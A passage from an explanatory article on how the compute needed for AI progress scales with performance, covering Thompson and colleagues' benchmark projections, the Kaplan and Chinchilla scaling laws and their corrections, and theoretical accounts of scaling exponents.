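| ImageNet, 5% error | 10^28 | 10^26 | 10^36 | 10^30 |
| ImageNet, 1% error | 10^37 | 10^33 | 10^129 | 10^92 |
| MS COCO, 30% error | 10^32 | 10^23 | 10^38 | 10^24 |
| MS COCO, 10% error | 10^53 | 10^31 | 10^116 | 10^49 |
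| CoNLL 2003, 2% error | 10^52 | 10^39 | 10^91 | 10^61 |

Every projected requirement in the table fell between the 2020 and 2022 versions, in one case by 67 orders of magnitude. The estimates for 5% error on ImageNet changed least. In the 2022 version, reaching that error rate takes an estimated 567 times as much compute, or about (9/5)^10.8, and costs around $10^9, down from $10^11 in the 2020 version.

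The projection clearly failed for object detection. The best COCO score rose from 53.3 to 63.3 between the two versions, so the error fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. With an exponent of 50, that improvement should have taken about 170,000 times as much compute. Instead, on the 2022 line, a model with 38.7% error takes about 10^22 FLOP, less than the 10^23 FLOP for 46.7% error on the 2020 line. The original slope came from 33 models of many different designs that varied widely in hardware burden but little in score, and a slope that close to zero was not a sound basis for extrapolation.

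Progress on the language benchmarks was slow. The best exact-match score on SQuAD rose from 89.9% to 90.6%, and the best English–French BLEU score rose from 45.6 to 46.4. The small gain on SQuAD is weak evidence that training compute rises steeply with performance, because the models were already well above the human score and had little room left to improve.

The compute projected in 2022 for 5% error on ImageNet no longer looks prohibitive. According to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, which suggests that the projected run would be large but feasible for a leading developer. Thompson and colleagues were right that the old benchmarks would get expensive, but this did not stop the field. The developers with the most compute chose to spend their largest budgets on language models, where they gained more from it than they would have from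 image classification.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also asked whether other kinds of computing show the same pattern. In a 2022 study of five fields, they collected decades of records on performance and computing power and found that performance rises by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase in computing power | Variance explained | Observations |
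|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the true structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Computing power means something different in nearly every row. For chess it is the number of positions a program examines per second, and for weather and oil it is the capacity of the organisation's supercomputers. It is the hardware burden only for protein folding. So the study mostly measures the computation needed to run programs, not to train them.

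In some of these fields, it is easy to see why computation grows so steeply. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each player has 10 options per turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million, so computation grows exponentially with depth. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Computation grows only polynomially with resolution, but forecast errors fall slowly as resolution improves.

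Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. They also fitted a power law, and again the records are not enough to tell which relationship is right. The power law explains less of the variance in chess (80% against 88%) and more in Go (63% against 49%), and in weather the two are within three points of each other.

For weather forecasting, the power-law fit gives the more pessimistic projection. The three-day forecast error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Halving it again would take roughly 30,000 times the computing power if each tenfold increase removes a third of a degree. It would take about 300 million times the computing power under the power-law fit, in which computing power grows as about the 28th power of 1/error.

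For chess and Go, a power law in Elo has no clear meaning because the scale has no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Differences in rating do have a meaning, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. The 242 points that a chess program gains from ten times the computing power therefore multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by about four. This means the odds grow as roughly the 0.6th power of computing power. In the chess records, the computing power required grows exponentially with Elo rating but polynomially with the odds of winning.

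The evidence that computing power caused the gains is weaker than the percentages in the table suggest, because two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one drives the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in performance between successive observations with changes in computing power. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power dropped from 242 Elo points to 93, and computing power explained 3% of the variance. In Go, the gain held up better, at 209 points. For weather, only the three-day forecast still showed a statistically significant effect. They note that the test is demanding because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

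The paper's main argument for causation comes from engineering practice. The US weather service, for example, tests whether a forecast improves when a model that must finish in one hour runs for two, and uses the results when deciding whether to buy new computers. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected to gain about 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the historical record.

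The two smaller data sets deserve less weight. For oil, Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but kept only BP, dropping ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so they removed a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew steadily over the same years, enough to add about 10 points a year by their estimate. The 43-point figure therefore depends on separating two large, opposing trends.

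For protein folding, only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate computing power, and one of the five is AlphaFold 2, which also introduced a new design. In a cleaner test described in an appendix, the team behind the folding project Rosetta@home ran one method with increasing amounts of computing. The study's text gives a gain of 3% to 8% per tenfold increase, depending on the difficulty of the protein. But the coefficients in its table, which are for a score from 0 to 1, equal only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. If the table is right, computing power alone produced a small fraction of the 6.7-point gain estimated for it by comparing different methods.

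### Records across models, or experiments within one family

On 16 July 2020, the writer Gwern criticised the first version of the study by Thompson and colleagues, listing a dozen papers on scaling that it had ignored. In many of these, researchers train one kind of model at several sizes and measure the error directly. In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues compare their study with such work and defend their historical method. Gwern was still unimpressed, though he granted that the new version at least acknowledged the earlier research.

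The defence is that an experiment on one family of models cannot capture innovation across the field, and that it can mislead when researchers start from a good model and shrink it. Thompson and colleagues imagine a leading model that would become useless if a single operation were removed from its training. On a plot of error against compute, it would seem to scale extremely well, but only because it is fragile.

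They suspect something similar of NASNet, a family of image classifiers designed by an automated search. Within the family, operations per pass grow only as (1/error)^5.3, compared with the exponent of 12.2 they find for the field. Extending NASNet's trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models would give an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record at the time. Since no NASNet was beating the record, they conclude that the family would not keep scaling at that rate. EfficientNet, a family that stays close to the best results at every size, has an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

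The EfficientNet comparison is more persuasive than the NASNet one. Nobody had trained a NASNet model of the required size, so Thompson and colleagues could not show that the line would have bent.

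## What do controlled scaling experiments show?

Benchmark records come from models that differ in design, data and tuning as well as compute. In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains models at many scales using the same architecture, training method and data source. Differences in error then come mainly from scale, so the results lie much closer to a smooth curve than the ImageNet records do.

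### Growing the training set

An early and broad example is *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They shuffled a large training set and split it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, over two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on one fixed set of test examples. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and took roughly 50 years of processor time.

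In every field, error fell as a power of the number of training examples once there was enough data to learn anything. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing. The best model size also grew as a power of the amount of data, but always more slowly than the data.

These exponents relate error to data. If parameters grow as n^q and error falls as n^(−r), compute grows as (1/error)^((1+q)/r). The last column gives the compute exponent from this formula, assuming that every model makes the same number of passes over its data.

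| Task and measure | Exponent for data (r) | Growth of model size (q) | Implied power of 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, top-5 error | 0.488 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| Images, top-1 error | 0.309 | 0.57 | 5.1 |
| Speech, character error | 0.299 | no clean estimate | – |
| Translation, token error | 0.128 | no estimate | – |
| Language by character, loss | 0.094 | 0.78 | 19 |
| Language by word, loss | 0.066 | 0.69 | 26 |

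The first two rows describe the same networks, yet compute grows as about the third power of 1/error on one measure and the fifth on the other. The fifth power is far below the 12.1 that Thompson and colleagues later found across the field. The language models look much worse, but their measure is total loss, which includes a part that no predictor could remove. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error. They saw this happen on toy problems but never reached it on real data, so they left the irreducible error out of their fits.

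### Loss as a power of compute

In 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI made compute itself one of the variables. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other two resources are plentiful:

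- Loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.076.
- Loss falls as the number of training tokens to the power −0.095.
- Loss falls as training compute to the power −0.050, if the developer chooses the best model size for each budget.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that as training compute C increases, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

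Taken literally, the compute law implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. The team knew that the minimum loss was above zero, but they left it out of the formula because they saw no sign that their models were getting near it.

### Chinchilla

Two years later a team at DeepMind came back to the question of how to divide the budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. One was to train each model size for several lengths of time and record which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. The last was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

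L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited training. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

All three methods implied that parameters and training text should grow in nearly equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

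### Why the two studies disagreed

Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all their models on the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. But a schedule lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end, and much of the final improvement depends on that. A run stopped halfway therefore does worse than one planned to be half as long. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

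The studies also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the word embeddings because the trend looked cleaner without them. Embeddings make up about 16 million of the 44 million parameters in the Chinchilla study's smallest model, but about 1% of those in its largest. Leaving them out therefore makes small models look much smaller and hardly affects large ones. The same fall in loss then appears to need a larger proportional increase in size, so the fitted exponent comes out too low. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the disagreement mainly to this choice and to the small size of the models in Kaplan's study. When they included the embeddings, the exponent for parameters rose from 0.135 to 0.366.

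Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested such explanations by recreating the older result. They copied the 2020 batch size, parameter count and learning-rate schedule. The schedule's warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, or nearly a third of a 5-billion-token run. These settings reproduced almost the same preference for large models, which is good evidence that the 2020 advice on splitting the budget came from the experimental set-up rather than from a property of language.

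### A corrected fit

The Chinchilla formula also had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the same formula to them.

| | Published fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E, irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α, exponent for parameters | 0.34 | 0.348 |
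| β, exponent for tokens | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The published values fitted the points poorly for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best solution, as one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. The early stop explained why the published confidence intervals were so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. It also explained why the formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula recommends about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

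Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper disagree with the listed architectures by up to 15%, but that ratio stays near 20 whichever counts they use. The irreducible loss, E, is less stable. In a deliberately harsh test that changed every model's parameter count by up to 40 million, E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90 and α from 0.20 to 0.48.

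### From the formula to a compute exponent

The Chinchilla formula gives loss as a function of the number of parameters N and training tokens D. To find how loss changes with compute, we need the lowest loss for each compute budget C, where C ≈ 6ND.

With C fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for text, so A/N^α falls while B/D^β rises. The total is lowest where a small percentage increase in N gains exactly as much as the matching percentage decrease in D loses:

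α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two parts of the excess loss therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink by the same factor. To shrink the excess loss by a factor of x, N must grow by x^(1/α) and D by x^(1/β). Compute is proportional to their product, so

C ∝ (1/excess loss)^(1/α + 1/β)

Excess loss falls with training compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). In the published fit, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15, and in Epoch AI's fit it is 0.178.

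Under the formula with the published values, halving the excess loss requires a model 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text, which multiplies compute by about 90. With Epoch AI's values, the factors are 7.3 and 6.7, and compute rises about 49-fold.

The fourth power turns up here too. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory suggests 1/2 for α, at least in simple networks, and at best 1/2 for β. Those values would make compute grow as the fourth power of 1/excess loss. The measured exponents are smaller, and they give a power of 5.6 to 6.5. (The next section takes up explanations for exponents like these.)

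### What it costs to halve the loss

By contrast, if loss falls as C^(−0.05), as in the 2020 law, compute grows as the 20th power of 1/loss, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the original chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

The figures of a million and 49 differ mostly because they refer to halving different quantities. The 2020 law's figure is for halving the total loss, while the Chinchilla figure is for halving only the part above the floor. The table uses each formula to calculate the compute needed to halve the total loss from three starting points.

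| Fall in total loss | Kaplan and colleagues | Chinchilla, published fit | Chinchilla, Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2.5 | 1 million times | 9,000 times | 5,600 times |
| 4 to 2 | 1 million times | 460,000 times | 1.1 million times |
| 3.6 to 1.8 | 1 million times | 120 million times | impossible |

In the middle row, Epoch AI's fit has a floor of 1.82, so halving the total loss from 4 to 2 cuts the excess above the floor from 2.18 to 0.18, a factor of twelve. This takes about a million times as much compute (12^5.6). The formula therefore requires little compute to halve the excess loss but as much as the 2020 law to halve the total loss. Under this fit, no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.82.

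The slope of the curve shows the same thing. Under Epoch AI's fit, the total loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute when it is around 2.5. A researcher who fitted a straight line in that neighbourhood, with no floor, would get the 2020 exponent. At Chinchilla's own size, where the fit gives a loss of about 1.97, the slope has dropped to 0.014. (The two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so equal losses do not mean equally good models.)

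Forethought noticed that Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on a log-log plot, and concluded that the resources needed to reduce loss grow faster than polynomially. This is right for total loss, because the compute required becomes infinite at a finite loss. But the same formula is an ordinary power law in terms of excess loss, which is the loss above that limit.

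### Image models level off too

A floor also appears in image recognition. Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained a family of image models built on the Transformer design and plotted their error rates against training compute. For more than two orders of magnitude the points followed a power law, but they departed from it at both ends:

error = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d accounts for the smallest models doing better than a pure power law predicts, since even an untrained model gets some answers right.

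E, the irreducible loss of a language model, should equal the unpredictability of the text. The floor c is an error rate, so it cannot be interpreted in quite the same way. Zhai and colleagues take c as support for a ceiling on ImageNet performance, which ambiguous and wrong labels would produce.

### How well do the experiments fix the floor?

If the compute needed for a better model depends so heavily on E, it matters how accurately researchers can estimate E. Nobody has observed it, so they infer it from how the curve bends over the range they have enough compute to train.

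Recent work shows how much the inference depends on the formula. The Chinchilla formula adds the two terms, so the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, analysed the losses in two grids of training runs that vary model size and training length. The larger grid, with 404 runs, comes from an earlier study by other researchers, and the Meta team trained the 134 models in the smaller one. Increasing both resources together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

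L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45 and predicted the loss of unseen runs better. For the largest held-out models on the smaller grid, they cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The new formula has the same best split between parameters and text, so the compute exponent is k times the old expression. The table shows what each version implies for the two grids.

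| Grid | Formula | Irreducible loss | Compute to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 runs | Additive | 0.45 | about 230 times |
| 404 runs | Coupled | 0.03 | about 15,000 times |
| 134 runs | Additive | 1.75 | about 70 times |
| 134 runs | Coupled | 1.14 | about 740 times |

On the larger grid, the fitted floor nearly vanishes and loss falls with compute at an exponent of roughly 0.07, close to the 0.05 reported in 2020. Videau and colleagues do not believe that the true floor is close to zero. They explain that a slowly falling term and a constant floor can produce the same bend, and that none of the runs is large enough to tell the two apart. The coupling was also much weaker (k of 0.77 to 0.90) on a grid of code models and on the original Chinchilla data, where the additive formula does about as well.

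Extrapolations can differ widely even when researchers agree on the formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard Chinchilla fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, their estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

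Some of that spread comes from careless fitting, because the standard method often stops short of the best available solution. But a better optimiser would not remove all of it. Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two curves fitted to an artificial data set were both within 1% of the best possible fit, yet the curves differed on compute by a factor of 75.

By contrast, Marin, an open community that trains language models, registered a prediction for a run of 10^23 FLOP before doing it, based on models trained with 300 times less compute. The model had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models. If the 10^23 FLOP run had the loss and slope that Epoch AI's fit implies for its compute, a 0.2% error in loss would correspond to an error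 of about 11% in compute.

The two results are compatible. Marin's runs are one of the four sets in *Ambiguous Fits*, so other curves also fit its data well and would have given different forecasts. The curve is so flat at large scale that a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. Scaling laws therefore predict the loss from a given amount of compute much better than the compute needed to reach a given loss, and a curve of training compute against performance requires the second, harder prediction.

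### When the text runs out

All of these compute exponents depend on the supply of fresh text growing with the model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. Nearly all the text in their experiments was new to the model.

If the supply of text is fixed and the model reads it once, the data term B/D^β stops falling and raises the minimum loss the model can reach. On Epoch AI's fit, even an infinitely large model trained on only the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla used would not get below a loss of 1.89. A developer with unlimited text would reach the same loss with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

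Kaplan and colleagues saw the effect directly when they trained models on small fixed portions of their data. Beyond a certain size, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not carry over to new text. They estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting.

A developer can also train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the additive formula to this case by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones, as Videau and colleagues describe.

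## Why does error fall as a power of compute, and when does it not?

A power law holds only in a middle range, between the loss from guessing and the irreducible loss, as Hestness and colleagues expected and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) sets out. A theory of how compute grows with performance has to explain why this range is so long and what sets the exponent within it.

Most theories give separate exponents for parameters and data. If the excess loss is the sum of a parameter term and a data term, as in the Chinchilla formula, compute grows as 1/(excess loss) raised to the sum of the reciprocals of these exponents.

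### Interpolating between examples

The intrinsic dimension of a data set, d, is the number of independent ways in which its examples vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may each contain a million pixels, but they differ only in angle, so d is 1. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a neural network learns to describe its inputs by the d quantities that vary and uses its remaining capacity to approximate the answer as a function of them.

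Their derivation divides the space of inputs into N small cubes and stores one value for each. In d dimensions, the cubes have sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the true function is smooth, the stored value is wrong by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). Storing a slope as well as a value reduces the error in each cube to the order of s², and the squared error to s⁴:

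excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan expect the exponent 4/d for them. Cross-entropy behaves like a squared error near its minimum, so it gives the same exponent.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to data. When D examples are scattered over a d-dimensional space, the nearest one to a new input is typically about D^(−1/d) away. A network that fits all the examples and varies smoothly between them has an excess loss of about D^(−4/d).

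When both exponents equal 4/d, compute grows as the power d/2 of 1/excess loss. This growth is polynomial for any given data set, but the compute needed to halve the excess loss grows exponentially with the dimension d. Halving it takes 32 times the compute if d is 10, about 1,000 times if d is 20 and a million times if d is 40. At d = 4, compute grows as the square of 1/excess loss. This is equivalent to the fourth power of 1/RMSE, which Thompson and colleagues derived from the 1/√n rate.

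A high dimension would also explain why the power law lasts so long. Doubling the resolution in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so models can grow by many orders of magnitude before noise in the data limits them.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data whose dimension they could set. They built "teacher" networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The measured exponent was almost exactly 4/d.

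In another test, the teacher added a function of three inputs to a function of six others. The exponent matched the value for six dimensions rather than nine, because a network can learn the two functions separately. The exponent is therefore at least 4/d, and loss falls faster when the problem has a simple structure.

Real data fit the theory less well. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement for small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, but Bahri and colleagues call the relationship on standard image sets "less clear". They found that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Merging the categories of a similar image set into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly.

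For language, the 2020 exponent for parameters, 0.076, implies a dimension of 53. The dimension measured from the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was above 90, although the method is less reliable above about 20. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, which allows for an irreducible loss, implies a dimension of only about 11, much further from the measured one. The theory gives 4/d as a minimum, so a larger exponent does not contradict it, but a minimum that is only about an eighth of the measured exponent is a weak prediction.

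Some researchers use the theory in reverse, inferring the dimension d from the exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers a dimension of at least 7.4 from a data exponent of 0.54 for models of molecules. This does not test the theory, because, as Sharma and Kaplan point out, the theory would be tautological for real data without an independent measurement of d.

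### Many separate skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a language model's ability consists of many separate skills, called quanta, such as adding numbers or recalling a particular fact. A network has either learned a given skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose the kth most useful skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need the others, so its excess loss is proportional to the sum of their shares:

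excess loss ∝ sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−a)/a

A power law in how often skills are useful therefore becomes a power law in loss, with an exponent smaller by one.

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and excess loss falls as N^(−a). Excess loss falls more slowly with data, because rare skills seldom appear in it. The nth most common skill appears about D × n^(−(a+1)) times in D tokens. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, n therefore grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). Compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows as the power 1 + 2/a of 1/excess loss, which is the seventh power for a = 1/3.

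Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial data set of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the puzzles follows a power law with a = 0.4, so some are much more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different scale for each puzzle, while the average loss fell smoothly in line with the theory.

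Language is harder to test because nobody has a list of the skills. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. Many of the groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24. The theory implied an exponent of −1.08, based on how loss fell with model size in Pythia, the family the small model belongs to.

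"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" puts the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more, which makes this a weak test. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 puts a between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both the 0.076 of 2020 and Chinchilla's 0.34. The paper describes its riskiest assumption as the idea that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes, which may be because each of those tokens depends on many skills or because learning is gradual.

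### Models that researchers can solve

Researchers can derive the whole learning curve for some simplified models. The best studied is kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs, using a formula called the kernel to measure similarity. Kernel regression amounts to linear regression on a large set of features, and very wide neural networks trained in small steps behave in much the same way. The data vary more along some directions in feature space than along others. The eigenvalue of a direction measures how much the data vary along it, and the spectrum is the list of eigenvalues.

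Bahri and colleagues consider a spectrum in which the ith eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+a)). Roughly speaking, D examples are enough to learn the D strongest directions, and the excess loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to D^(−a). This is the same sum as in the skills model, with directions in place of skills. On data of intrinsic dimension d, the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures the kernel's smoothness. If they fall no faster, the exponent a is t/d.

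The spectrum sets the exponent only for the scarce resource. When developers increase a resource that is already plentiful, the model's error approaches the limit set by the scarce one. Bahri and colleagues find that the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the plentiful resource, an exponent of 1, regardless of the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls such scaling trivial.

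Several newer papers generalise these formulas. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives a data exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/b), where b is the rate at which the eigenvalues fall and s measures how smooth the target function is. With s = 1, raising b from 1 to 2 raises the exponent from 0.67 to 0.80.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) gives (A − 1)/(A × B) as the exponent for training steps, where A describes how quickly pattern frequency falls with rank and B describes how strongly training favours frequent patterns. The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, changes only a constant factor. Setting B = 1 and A = a + 1 gives a/(a + 1), the exponent of the skills model. In *Coupled Scaling* (2026), the loss late in training depends on how much of the target lies in the weakest directions.

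These derivations mostly assume that the features stay fixed during training, whereas language models learn their own. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the text instead. A model can use a word n places back only if the correlation between tokens n places apart exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D with the amount of training data D. If this correlation falls as n^(−b), the length of useful context grows as D^(1/(2b)). Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as n^(−g) with context length n, the excess loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

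Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in two collections of text.

| Text | g | b | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

Small Transformers trained on each collection followed the predicted slopes, although Cagnetta and colleagues had fitted no parameters to the learning curves. They did estimate g from the losses of trained models, because counting every long context is infeasible. The test was still much stricter than the one applied to the skills model. But the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, and the predicted exponents are about half the exponent of 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

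### Are the exponents the same for all text?

The skills model and the kernel models obtain a power law in loss by assuming one in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that the data doesn't need to contain one. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still fell towards its floor as a power of parameters and of data, with exponents of about 1.0 and 0.75. Curves that approach the floor exponentially fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

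In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of language models determine the exponents and that the data mostly affect the constants. They treat training time and model size separately.

A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the corrections that drive training shrink as a power law, and the loss due to incomplete training falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Since a model usually trains on its text only once, loss also falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the amount of text. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the same exponent in toy models with a single softmax layer that had to produce sharply peaked probabilities.

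Liu and Gore argue that loss falls in inverse proportion to both a model's width and its depth. Width is how many numbers represent each token, and a wider model has less interference between the concepts it stores. Depth is the number of layers, whose errors partly average out. The number of parameters, N, grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3) and loss falls as N^(−1/3). Combined with the same exponent for data, this makes compute grow as the sixth power of 1/excess loss, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute.

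The sixth power falls within the range of 5.6 to 6.5 implied by the Chinchilla fits. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time to four Pythia models and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. However, the agreement depends on adding the terms together. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues gave a compute exponent less than half of 1/6 on their larger grid.

Barkeshli and colleagues also replaced real text with output from simpler and simpler language models. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became less predictable, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. These results don't fit a single set of exponents for all text, but they may be compatible with Liu and Gore's hypothesis, which covers only cases where the next token is fairly predictable. Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 may describe early training and the cube root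 later training.

### Choosing the training examples

Every power law so far assumes that training examples are a random sample. Random examples become less informative as a model improves, because it already handles most of them correctly. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studies data pruning, in which a developer ranks a large pool of examples by difficulty and trains on only some of them.

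In theory, the error of a perceptron, a one-layer classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary, falls as 1/D when it trains on D random examples. Keeping only the hardest examples helps if the pool is large, but if the pool is small, it is better to keep the easiest. If the developer always keeps the same share of the pool, error falls faster at first but then returns to the 1/D rate. If the share shrinks as the pool grows, each extra example keeps adding useful information, and error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

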